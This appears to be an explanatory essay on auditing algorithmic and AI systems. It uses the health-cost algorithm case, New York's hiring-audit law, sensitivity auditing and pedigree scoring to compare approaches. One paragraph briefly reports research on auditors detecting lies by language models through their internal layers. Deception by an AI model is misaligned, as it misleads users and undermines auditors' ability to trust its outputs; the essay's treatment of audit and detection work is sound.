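# Auditing AI systems by examining assumptions, involving affected people and red teaming

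## What an AI audit is and what a checklist can miss

An AI audit systematically compares an AI system's behaviour, or the process that built it, with stated expectations. Companies use audits to find faults in their products, regulators use them to enforce rules, and journalists, academics and campaign groups use them to show the public how a system works in practice. Many auditors work from a checklist, a fixed set of requirements and thresholds chosen before the audit starts and applied to every system of the same kind. A system can satisfy a sensible checklist and still do serious harm, as a piece of American health-care software did for years.

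### The health-cost algorithm

Health systems in the United States run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

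Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia were also worse.

The cause was that the software predicted spending, which hospitals treated as a measure of need. It used a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs) to forecast each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Treating spending as need was plausible because sick people cost more than healthy ones, but spending also depends on whether a sick person gets to a doctor and what the doctor orders. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, transport, work and child care, to Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and to doctors who treat them differently.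 Whatever each factor contributes, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Software that forecast spending accurately was therefore bound to rank Black patients as healthier than they were.

To measure the damage, the researchers simulated a selection with no such gap. They swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the simulation sorted patients by how ill they turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance. When the researchers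 trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% Black under one that predicted chronic conditions. This comparison is a better guide to what a hospital could gain by changing the target.

An auditor with a conventional list could have examined this software and found little wrong:

| Check | What the auditor would have found |
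|---|---|
| Does the software use race as an input? | No. |
| Does a given score mean the same future cost for both groups? | Very nearly. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. |
| Do doctors have a say in who enrols? | Yes, though they changed little. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black; a random draw among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. |
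| Do patients with the same score have the same health needs? | No. |

Only the last check exposes the fault, and an auditor must decide what the software is for before running it. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) asks auditors to write down the ideal target (what the algorithm should predict), find out the actual target (what it does predict), and compare the two. Finding the actual target can be difficult. In the guide's worked example, the head of a health team describes the software as a "risk engine" that predicts risk, and the auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that "risk" means next year's costs.

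The guide contrasts this fault with that of the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Oximeters measure the right quantity but do it badly in Black patients, so a routine comparison of accuracy between groups can reveal the problem. The same comparison would have made the health software look sound, because it predicted the wrong quantity well for everyone. The guide reports from experience that choosing the wrong target is by far the more common fault.

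A checklist can cover the choice of prediction target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for tools that forecast hospital readmissions, includes an item on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and cites the health-cost case as the reason. But a checklist covers only the failures its writers already knew about, and an item like this one requires an investigation, while most need only a yes or no. Obermeyer and colleagues could answer it because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the scores.

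The case also doesn't suggest that the manufacturer was hiding anything. After the researchers finished their analysis and contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

### Who audits, and what they can see

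Definitions of an audit differ on where the auditor's expectations come from. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) refers to compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the auditor state some expectations, judge a specific system by them, work separately from the team that built it, and aim to hold someone to account. It divides the work into four stages: discovering which harms to look for, setting the standards, analysing performance, and communicating the result. An auditor who receives a fixed list starts at the third stage, because whoever wrote the list has already done the first two, which is where the problem arose in the health-cost case.

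*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sorts auditors into three groups by their tie to the developer. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a contractor such as a consulting firm does the work for a fee. A third-party auditor has no contract with the developer. Obermeyer and colleagues were third-party auditors in this strict sense, because they took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they had finished their analysis. Usage varies, however. Birhane and colleagues count hired contractors as "internal" auditors, while the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. How much independence an audit needs is disputed.

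Access varies as much as independence does, and auditors distinguish three levels:

- **Outputs only**, or black-box access. The auditor feeds inputs to the system and records what comes back.
- **Model internals**, or white-box access. The auditor can also inspect the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the activity of its internal layers.
- **Documents and staff.** The auditor can read records of how the developer built, trained and governs the system, and can interview the people responsible. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the most capable AI systems to have this along with the internals, in proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to give.

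Outside researchers often see only a system's outputs, while a developer's own team may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, how far they could see into a model and how many queries they could make. For estimating the gap between two groups in a classifier's average predictions, extra queries and larger auditing networks helped more than a view of the internals. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer who had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. For spotting lies by large language models, most of the benefit came from opening a single internal layer, the one nearest the output. The first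 two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems. The general lesson is easier to accept, and the health-cost study supports it. That study required the model's predictions and medical records, but not access to the model's internals.

### Reliability, validity, proxies and ground truth

Four terms from the study of measurement make it easier to say what went wrong.

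*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is when nothing relevant has changed. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when a person steps on it several times in a minute.

*Validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, a written test on road signs may give a learner the same mark every time, but it has little validity as a measure of how well the learner drives. A valid measurement must still be reliable, because marks that vary at random cannot track anyone's driving.

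A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A visitor to an unfamiliar town who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using the queue as a proxy for the quality of the food. The proxy fails when the queue is long for another reason, such as the restaurant being next to a cathedral that draws tourists.

*Ground truth* means the measurements that people accept as correct and use to judge a system's outputs. For a rain forecast, this might be the reading of a rain gauge. If a tree shelters the gauge, a forecaster who accurately predicts the rainfall will score worse than one who has learned to predict the gauge's readings.

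The health software used spending as a proxy for need, and the industry also treated spending as the ground truth when judging the software. The spending figures were a dependable record of money spent, but they had limited validity as a measure of need, and less for Black patients than for white ones. Outside review did not help because it used the same measure. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it scored them on how well they predicted cost. Similar substitutions occur in other fields. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* points out that lenders have data on income but none on creditworthiness itself, and that courts have data on arrests and convictions but none on criminality.

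### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and red teaming

*Evaluation* is the broadest of several terms for activities that resemble auditing. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. A chart of how closely the health software's scores track spending would be an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a stated expectation and draws a conclusion.

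An *impact assessment* is a structured account of whom a system may help or harm, in what way and how much, and what will be done about any harm. Organisations usually write their own, often before a system goes into use. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes it from an external audit partly for that reason and partly because an audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on. A hospital could have written an impact assessment that named Black patients as a group at risk without testing whether the scores served them badly.

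*Red teaming* is a search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries or demanding users. A red team testing the health software might have invented a gravely ill patient who rarely managed to see a doctor, then checked how low the patient's score was. Red teaming can reveal failures, but finding none does not prove that a system is sound.

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use these words interchangeably. If a vendor tells a hospital that it has "assessed" its product, the hospital cannot tell whether anyone compared the product with a standard, or whether that person was free to report a failure. Even "red teaming" alone can refer to incompatible tasks. Bogen notes that some organisations use it to discover harms nobody foresaw, which calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their approach. Others use it to check whether a particular safeguard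 holds, which may call for specialists and a strict protocol. An organisation that has not decided which of these it wants may design an exercise that does neither well.

### Four views of how to audit

If a checklist that seems sound can pass a system like the health software, auditors have four main ways to respond. The first is to keep fixed criteria and improve them, because everyone can then see what a system had to satisfy. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software takes this approach. The second is to examine the assumptions behind a system, such as the belief that cost reflects need. *Sensitivity auditing*, which comes from the study of models used in policy, is a developed method for doing this. The third is to give the people a system is used on, or whose lives it changes, the power to decide what counts as an impact before anyone measures it. The fourth is to attack the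 system, since some failures appear only when somebody is trying to cause them.

An auditor can combine these approaches. Affected patients might name a harm, an examination of assumptions might trace it to the choice of target, and a new criterion might then stop the next vendor from repeating it. But supporters of the different approaches disagree about what an audit is for. A regulator deciding whether a product may be sold wants a verdict that a second auditor would also reach, which favours narrow questions with thresholds set in advance. Bogen grants that such specific tests are good at forcing action, but warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry. Ragnedda and Ruiu are more suspicious of the verdict itself. They argue that if the audit begins only after an institution has chosen the objective, it may certify an unequal policy and present a political choice about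 what to predict to the public with an auditor's authority.

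## The case for auditing against fixed criteria

Supporters of fixed criteria argue that a regulator can justify banning a product, or a hospital rejecting one, only by pointing to criteria set in advance. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, employees of BABL AI, a firm that sells this kind of audit, describe in detail a "criterion audit" modeled on financial audits. The auditor must be able to check each criterion against evidence and give a clear opinion on whether the system meets it. A system passes only if it meets every criterion. The auditor publishes the criteria with the result, so that readers know what a pass covers.

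If ten vendors each commission an audit of their own design, a buyer cannot compare the ten reports. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) accept that one-off assessments may find much the same problems as standardised ones. They argue that standardising also holds every organisation to the same expectations and makes the results comparable.

Fixed criteria let a second auditor check the first. Given the same data and formula, both should get the same number, and if they don't, someone can find the mistake. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini point out in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that a company's claim to have passed an audit is hard to verify when auditors share no standard.

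Fixed criteria also limit the auditor's discretion. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the data can pick one that flatters the client, who is often paying for the audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call this "discrimination-hacking" in *Auditing the Audits*, by analogy with scientists who try statistical tests until one looks significant. Criteria written beforehand leave less room for this and give an honest auditor something to point to when a client objects. They also give a regulator something to enforce, since a city can fine a company for omitting a number the law requires but would struggle to fine one for not looking hard enough for problems.

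The last argument is cost. Many organisations run dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and few could afford to give each one an investigation like the one that exposed the health-cost software. Modest checks on all of them may well prevent more harm than excellent investigations of a few. BABL AI's method keeps the price down by having the company run its own tests, after which the auditor checks the evidence.

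### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

The best test of these arguments so far is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since it took effect in July 2023, employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine violators $500 to $1,500 a day.

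The audit centres on one number, the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool sends 60 of 200 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants through to an interview:

- selection rate for men: 60 / 200 = 0.30
- selection rate for women: 21 / 100 = 0.21
- impact ratio for women: 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The men have the highest selection rate, so their ratio is 1.00. If a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two.

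American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.70 falls short; the tool would have had to select 24 women to reach 0.80. Local Law 144 uses the same formula but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.10, has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

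A perfect ratio also would not answer the employer's main question, which is whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. If the tool had selected 30 of the 100 women, their ratio would be 1.0. A tool that picked the least capable 30% of each group would get the same ratio, and one that picked at random would come close, because the formula uses only how many people applied and how many got through. To find out whether the tool predicts performance, an auditor would need to know how the people hired turned out, just as Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' diagnoses as well as their bills.

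### Missing audits: scope and enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students at Cornell University act as job seekers in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites, and the researchers confirmed that they had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards firms that recruit Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

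The researchers explain why nobody outside the companies can tell whether this is mass law-breaking. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

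For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists about the law between July and December 2023. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the rules said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a low ratio on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year on the researchers' reading.

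The published numbers are weaker evidence of such hiding than they first appear. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, whereas auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. But the auditors were talking about tools, not individual ratios, and a typical report contains about 30 ratios. Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The auditors' testimony about unpublished reports is more persuasive. So is the case of an employer that took down a report with low ratios for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

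Enforcement was also poor. The department relied on complaints, but job seekers can't easily complain about software they don't know is being used. The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and reviewed the bias audits poorly. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries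 out such audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

None of this is an argument against auditing with fixed criteria. Employers could have avoided an open-ended investigation just as easily, and an agency that failed to notice a missing table of ratios would probably not have noticed a shallow inquiry. The problem with scope arguably came from fixing too little in advance, since the law let employers judge whether they needed an audit at all. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and that test would be easy to include in a checklist.

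### Flaws in the measurements

Other problems do lie in the criteria. By definition an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the denominator is the highest rate of any group. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A, 21 of 100 from group B and 3 of 5 from group C. Group C is tiny, but its selection rate of 0.60 is the highest:

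| Comparison group | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Ratio for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the most-selected group | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| A, because C is too small to count | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.00, if reported |

Two competent auditors could report 0.35 and 0.70 for the same group, which undermines the claim that anyone can repeat the audit. Adding one sentence to the rules would fix this problem.

The choice of data leaves even more leeway. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half female. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors may also exclude particular periods from the historical data, as long as they disclose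 this in the report. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had filled in applicants' scores with a random-number generator, which will produce ratios close to 1 for any tool.

Missing information about applicants matters more because it is so common. In 83% of the published audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that another 50 people in the first example, all women, had not stated their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's ratio would be 0.47 instead of 0.70. If it selected them all, the women's selection rate would be 1.58 times the men's. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that 70% of the reported ratios, which employers give to two decimal places, could be below 0.8 if the missing applicants were counted.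 They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty.

The measure for scoring tools has a different weakness. It compares how often each group scores above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs, usually without disclosing them. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 candidates and all 20 are men, the published ratio is still 1.0.

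A supporter of fixed criteria can answer nearly all of this by writing better criteria. BABL AI's list for Local Law 144 has 14 items, and eight of them concern the calculation. For instance, the company must define what counts as a good outcome for a candidate and justify the choice between interviews and job offers. The other six cover whether someone in the company is accountable for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. Auditors are supposed to use what they learn from one part when they check the others. If the risk assessment records that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking the ratios should ask whether the calculation accounts for page position.

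This list is much better than the city's, but it still covers only bias and not whether the tool picks good employees. No one has shown that it works where the city's thinner version failed. Its designers admit that the market favors lenient auditors, because companies can choose the one most likely to pass them. Gerchick and colleagues mention one auditor that issued pass marks, and they found no published audit in which it failed anyone.

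New York's experience therefore provides only limited evidence for or against fixed criteria. The city set a formula but no threshold, so no tool could fail the audit. As a result, it did not test the argument from enforcement, which is probably the strongest one for this approach.

### Standards boards

Even a good list of audit criteria becomes outdated. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. In less than a year, OpenAI replaced the underlying model and added the ability to handle images. An audit standard written for the original product would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023.

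A system can also become riskier while the model stays the same. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which chained together multiple instances of a language model to make and follow plans. People had assumed that a model that only produced text could not carry out a multi-stage project, and according to Manheim and colleagues no internal audit had tested for that use. A model that can't help a bioterrorist today could become able to when better tools for designing biological molecules appear.

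They even say that the usual way of producing standards does harm, because organisations end up with a pile of inconsistent documents that nobody follows. They want a permanent board with a mandate to write audit standards and keep revising them, as accounting has and as regulators do for nuclear power and medicines. The board would look at how a company collects data, trains its models and responds to warnings from staff, as well as at the finished product. People harmed by AI systems would have a say in what auditors examine.

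A board of this kind could have dealt quickly with New York's disputes over comparison groups and missing data. But it would lose some of the advantage of fixed criteria, because results under this year's rules may not be comparable with last year's. The city had a minor version of this problem when it switched the measure for scoring tools from the average to the median during implementation. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the switch had caused delays and extra work. A board could reduce the problem by dating each version of its rules and asking auditors to report the old measure alongside the new one for a while.

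Lobbying is a harder problem. If a board rewrote definitions every year, the companies that persuaded New York to narrow one definition would have reason to keep lobbying it. Researchers at BABL AI also worry that industry will capture the standards. The board would also depend on other people to make discoveries like that of Obermeyer and colleagues before it could turn them into criteria.

### Scored questionnaires and other lists

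Canada's federal government uses a fixed list at an earlier stage. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts an automated decision system into service. Officials answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the data and the people the decisions will affect, and each answer carries points. One group of questions produces a score for the system's potential impact, and another a score for the safeguards in place.

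The impact score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, each covering about 25 points. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it may deduct 15% from the impact score. A system at 54% would then drop from level III to level II. The level determines the department's obligations. At levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision.

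The questionnaire is an impact assessment, like the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, rather than an audit, because officials describe their own system and nobody independent compares its behaviour with a standard. As a fixed list, it has the usual strengths. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, and the public can read the answers because departments have to publish them. It also has the usual weaknesses. The points for each answer depend on somebody's judgement, and officials who believed that spending measured medical need could complete the questionnaire without discovering their mistake.

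Critics of checklists also use lists. Sensitivity auditing has seven rules, and a careful red team writes down what will count as a failure before it attacks anything. The dispute is over whether a list ends an inquiry or starts one, and the impact ratio can be used either way. Groves and colleagues explain that in American employment law, when the ratio falls below 0.8, regulators have traditionally looked further and the employer has had to justify how it selects people. Under Local Law 144, the employer posts the same ratio on its website and doesn't have to do anything more with it until the next year.

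## How auditors find and rank a system's assumptions

An auditor who uses New York's impact ratio assumes that a hiring tool's choices mean something. Auditors who favour examining assumptions first ask what must be true for a system's output to mean what its users think it means. They write down each answer as an assumption and question it.

Some assumptions seem too obvious to state. When companies use large language models to check whether they are complying with a regulation, anyone relying on the verdict assumes that it depends on what the regulation says. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested this by giving models the same cases with a different rule. In most cases the verdict hardly depended on the rule, because the models could largely work out the expected answer from the description of the situation. Changing the rule had much more effect in the minority of cases where the models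 gave the correct verdict with the original rule but not without any rule. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of case, so a bank could buy a highly accurate checker that keeps giving the old answers after the regulator changes the rule.

Auditors cannot rely only on developers to list a system's assumptions. In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) point out that people who build a model over a long period may forget what they assumed along the way. They cite the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks modellers could recover many of their assumptions only by redoing the work.

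Developers of a machine learning system may never have stated its assumptions. Borgonovo (2022), in *Mind the Assumptions*, distinguishes models of phenomena, whose equations come from a theory, from models of data, for which an analyst picks a general mathematical form and fits it to the data. An engineer who uses the standard equation for groundwater flow can list the conditions under which it holds, but no comparable theory explains why the way people play a computer game should predict how well they will do a job.

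### From sensitivity analysis to sensitivity auditing

Modellers already use *sensitivity analysis* to find out which inputs matter. They vary the uncertain inputs and measure how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the result. But they can vary only what is in the model. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in the United States. The safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeps through the rock at no more than 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found traces of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as a uniform block, but it has cracks, which they could not have discovered by trying different seepage rates between 0 and 1 millimetre a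 year.

*Sensitivity auditing* extends the analysis to the whole modelling process, including who chose the question, what they left out and who stands to gain. Saltelli and colleagues, who had public policy models in mind, think that people can use mathematics to confuse others. Saltelli (2017), in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*, counts algorithms as models too, and *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) extends sensitivity auditing to the internals of language models.

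An imaginary hiring tool can illustrate the method's seven rules. Applicants to a chain of call centres play six short computer games. The software compares their play with that of the staff managers rate highest, and gives each applicant a "fit score" from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores 70 or more gets an interview. The vendor promises that the tool will cut the number of recruits who leave within a year by 18.4%.

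1. *Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics.* Large models command respect and discourage criticism, even when their size adds nothing. If the vendor boasts of 4,000 behavioural signals, the auditor can check whether the score from a single game predicts just as well.
2. *Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude.* The auditor looks for whatever the developers took for granted. Here they assumed that managers rate staff fairly, that good employees play in a recognisable way, and that an applicant with an old phone plays under the same conditions as one with a new laptop.
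3. *Detect garbage in, garbage out.* The phrase usually means that bad data produce bad results. Here it means that somebody has understated the uncertainty of the inputs to make the output look definite, or exaggerated it to prevent a decision. The figure of 18.4% is suspicious if it comes from a trial with 50 recruits. Lo Piano and colleagues criticise a real study that predicted a 438-million-hectare fall in the world's farmland by 2050, although estimates of its present extent are uncertain by about 20%.
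4. *Find sensitive assumptions before they find you.* Suppose that a different set of applicants would pass if the software learned from sales figures instead of managers' ratings. The vendor should discover this before a rejected applicant's lawyer does.
5. *Aim for transparency.* Outsiders should be able to understand the analysis and, if possible, repeat it. The call-centre chain cannot do either if the vendor keeps the scoring method secret.
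6. *Do the right sums.* A correct calculation may answer the wrong question. If recruits leave because they hate night shifts, choosing different recruits will not help much, and the staff could have told the vendor so. The health-cost software failed on this rule.
7. *Explore the whole space of assumptions.* The auditor varies all the uncertain assumptions together and looks at the effect on the result that matters, in this case who gets an interview.

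The rules overlap, and auditors can apply them in any order. There is little evidence for them. Lo Piano and colleagues describe applications of the rules to international school tests, nutrition policy, water management and food supply, but these are criticisms of work other people had already finished, and the method's own developers wrote most of them. They show that the rules can find plausible faults, but not that anyone made a better decision as a result.

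### Why one change at a time is not enough

Many modellers test an assumption by changing it, putting it back and moving on to the next. Saltelli and colleagues compare this with testing a scaffold made of several stairs by shaking one stair at a time. Suppose that the same applicant would get these scores from the imaginary hiring tool:

| | Has played similar games | Has never played them |
|---|---|---|
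| New laptop | 80 | 76 |
| Old phone | 76 | 55 |

Each disadvantage alone lowers the applicant's score by four points. Together they lower it to 55, because beginners rely on on-screen hints and the old phone shows those hints too late. An auditor who tested the disadvantages separately would expect a combined drop of eight points, to 72, which would get the applicant an interview.

Changing one assumption at a time leaves most combinations untested. Ten assumptions with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, and this method tests 11 of them.

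Saltelli recommends varying everything together and then dividing up the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread around their average. For three independent assumptions, the shares add up as follows:

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1

S₁ is the share that the first assumption contributes by itself, S₁₂ is the share from the interaction between the first and the second, and so on. The *total index* of the first assumption adds up every share in which it plays a part:

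T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃

The hiring example has two assumptions. If all four combinations are equally common, the device accounts for 40.6% of the variance by itself, experience for 40.6%, and their interaction for the remaining 18.8%. Each assumption's total index is its own share plus the interaction, or 59.4%. Before setting an assumption aside, an auditor should check that its total index is close to zero, because an assumption that accounts for little of the variance by itself may still do harm in combination with others.

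The results depend on the ranges the auditor tries. Borgonovo analysed a classic formula for how many units a factory should order at once. Interactions between the inputs accounted for only 1% of the variance in the result across the inputs' full range, but they mattered when all three inputs jumped from their lowest values to their highest.

### Pedigree scores

An auditor can easily rerun the software on a different phone, but can't test an assumption about managers' fairness by changing a setting. Auditors can instead rate how well founded such an assumption is. The usual method comes from NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz published in 1990 to show the quality of numbers used in policy. The vendor's promise would have a numeral (18.4), a unit (per cent), a spread (perhaps from 5 to 30), an assessment by experts (perhaps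 "optimistic") and a *pedigree*, which records how somebody arrived at the number.

Experts score the pedigree on several criteria, each with a five-point scale, typically from 0 to 4. Saltelli and colleagues list four criteria that suit a measured quantity. The last column below applies them to the managers' ratings as a measure of how good an employee is:

| Criterion | Best case | Worst case | Managers' ratings |
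|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the proxy | The quantity itself | Something with no clear link to it | 2: managers see only part of the work |
| Empirical basis | Large sample, direct measurement | Crude speculation | 3: ratings exist for 400 staff |
| Rigour of the method | Best available practice | No discernible rigour | 1: each manager has different standards |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements | None | 0: nobody has compared the ratings with other records |

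The median is 1.5 out of 4, but the individual scores are more useful for deciding what to do next. Comparing the ratings with customers' complaints would take little effort and might raise the lowest score.

### The Dutch power lines

In a Dutch study, experts did this for an estimate that influenced government policy. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the government, concluded that childhood leukaemia was fairly consistently associated with living near overhead power lines. A ministry asked RIVM, the national public health institute, how many children would be affected if the lines caused the disease. RIVM estimated how far magnetic fields of various strengths extend from the lines, counted the homes in each zone, used that count to estimate the number of residents and then the number of children, and applied the increase in risk found in studies from several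 countries. It calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110. Partly because of this work, the government advised local authorities to avoid new situations in which children spend long periods close to power lines.

In *Onzekerheden en aannames in kwantitatieve analyse gezondheidsrisico van hoogspanningslijnen* ("Uncertainties and assumptions in quantitative analysis of the health risk of power lines"), De Jong, Wardekker and van der Sluijs (2010) identified 35 assumptions in the calculation by reading the documents behind it and interviewing four experts. Six people then met for a workshop: van der Sluijs, someone who had redone the calculation for RIVM, three people from KEMA (the energy consultancy that had worked out the magnetic fields) and one from the Health Council.

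The participants first corrected the list. Each then chose the nine assumptions with the most effect on the result, and the researchers combined the choices into a group ranking. After discussing an assumption, each participant scored it from 0 to 4 on six criteria, which replaced NUSAP's four because those suit measurements better than assumptions. The six were: how far a lack of data, time or money had forced the choice, how plausible the assumption was, whether alternatives existed, whether experts agreed with it, whether stakeholders agreed with it, and how much the researcher's own views and interests could have affected it. The participants scored the assumption's influence on the result separately.

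| Rank | Assumption | Median pedigree | Influence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fields from power lines cause childhood leukaemia | 1.5 | Large |
| 2 | Power lines are the main source of differences in children's exposure | 3 | Large, though one participant saw almost none |
| 3 | The long-term average field does the harm | 0.5 | Large |
| 4 | There is a threshold for the effect | 0.5 | Large |
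| 5 | The current in the year before diagnosis is typical of the period in which the disease developed | 3 | Small |

Saltelli and colleagues summarise the case by saying that the most influential assumptions had the lowest pedigree. That is true of the third and fourth assumptions and roughly true of the first, but not of the second. Participants found the second close to speculation, with a median of 0.5 for plausibility, but it got a good overall score because it did well on most of the other criteria. The discussion also led the group to decide that the fifth assumption, which it had ranked among the most influential, hardly mattered.

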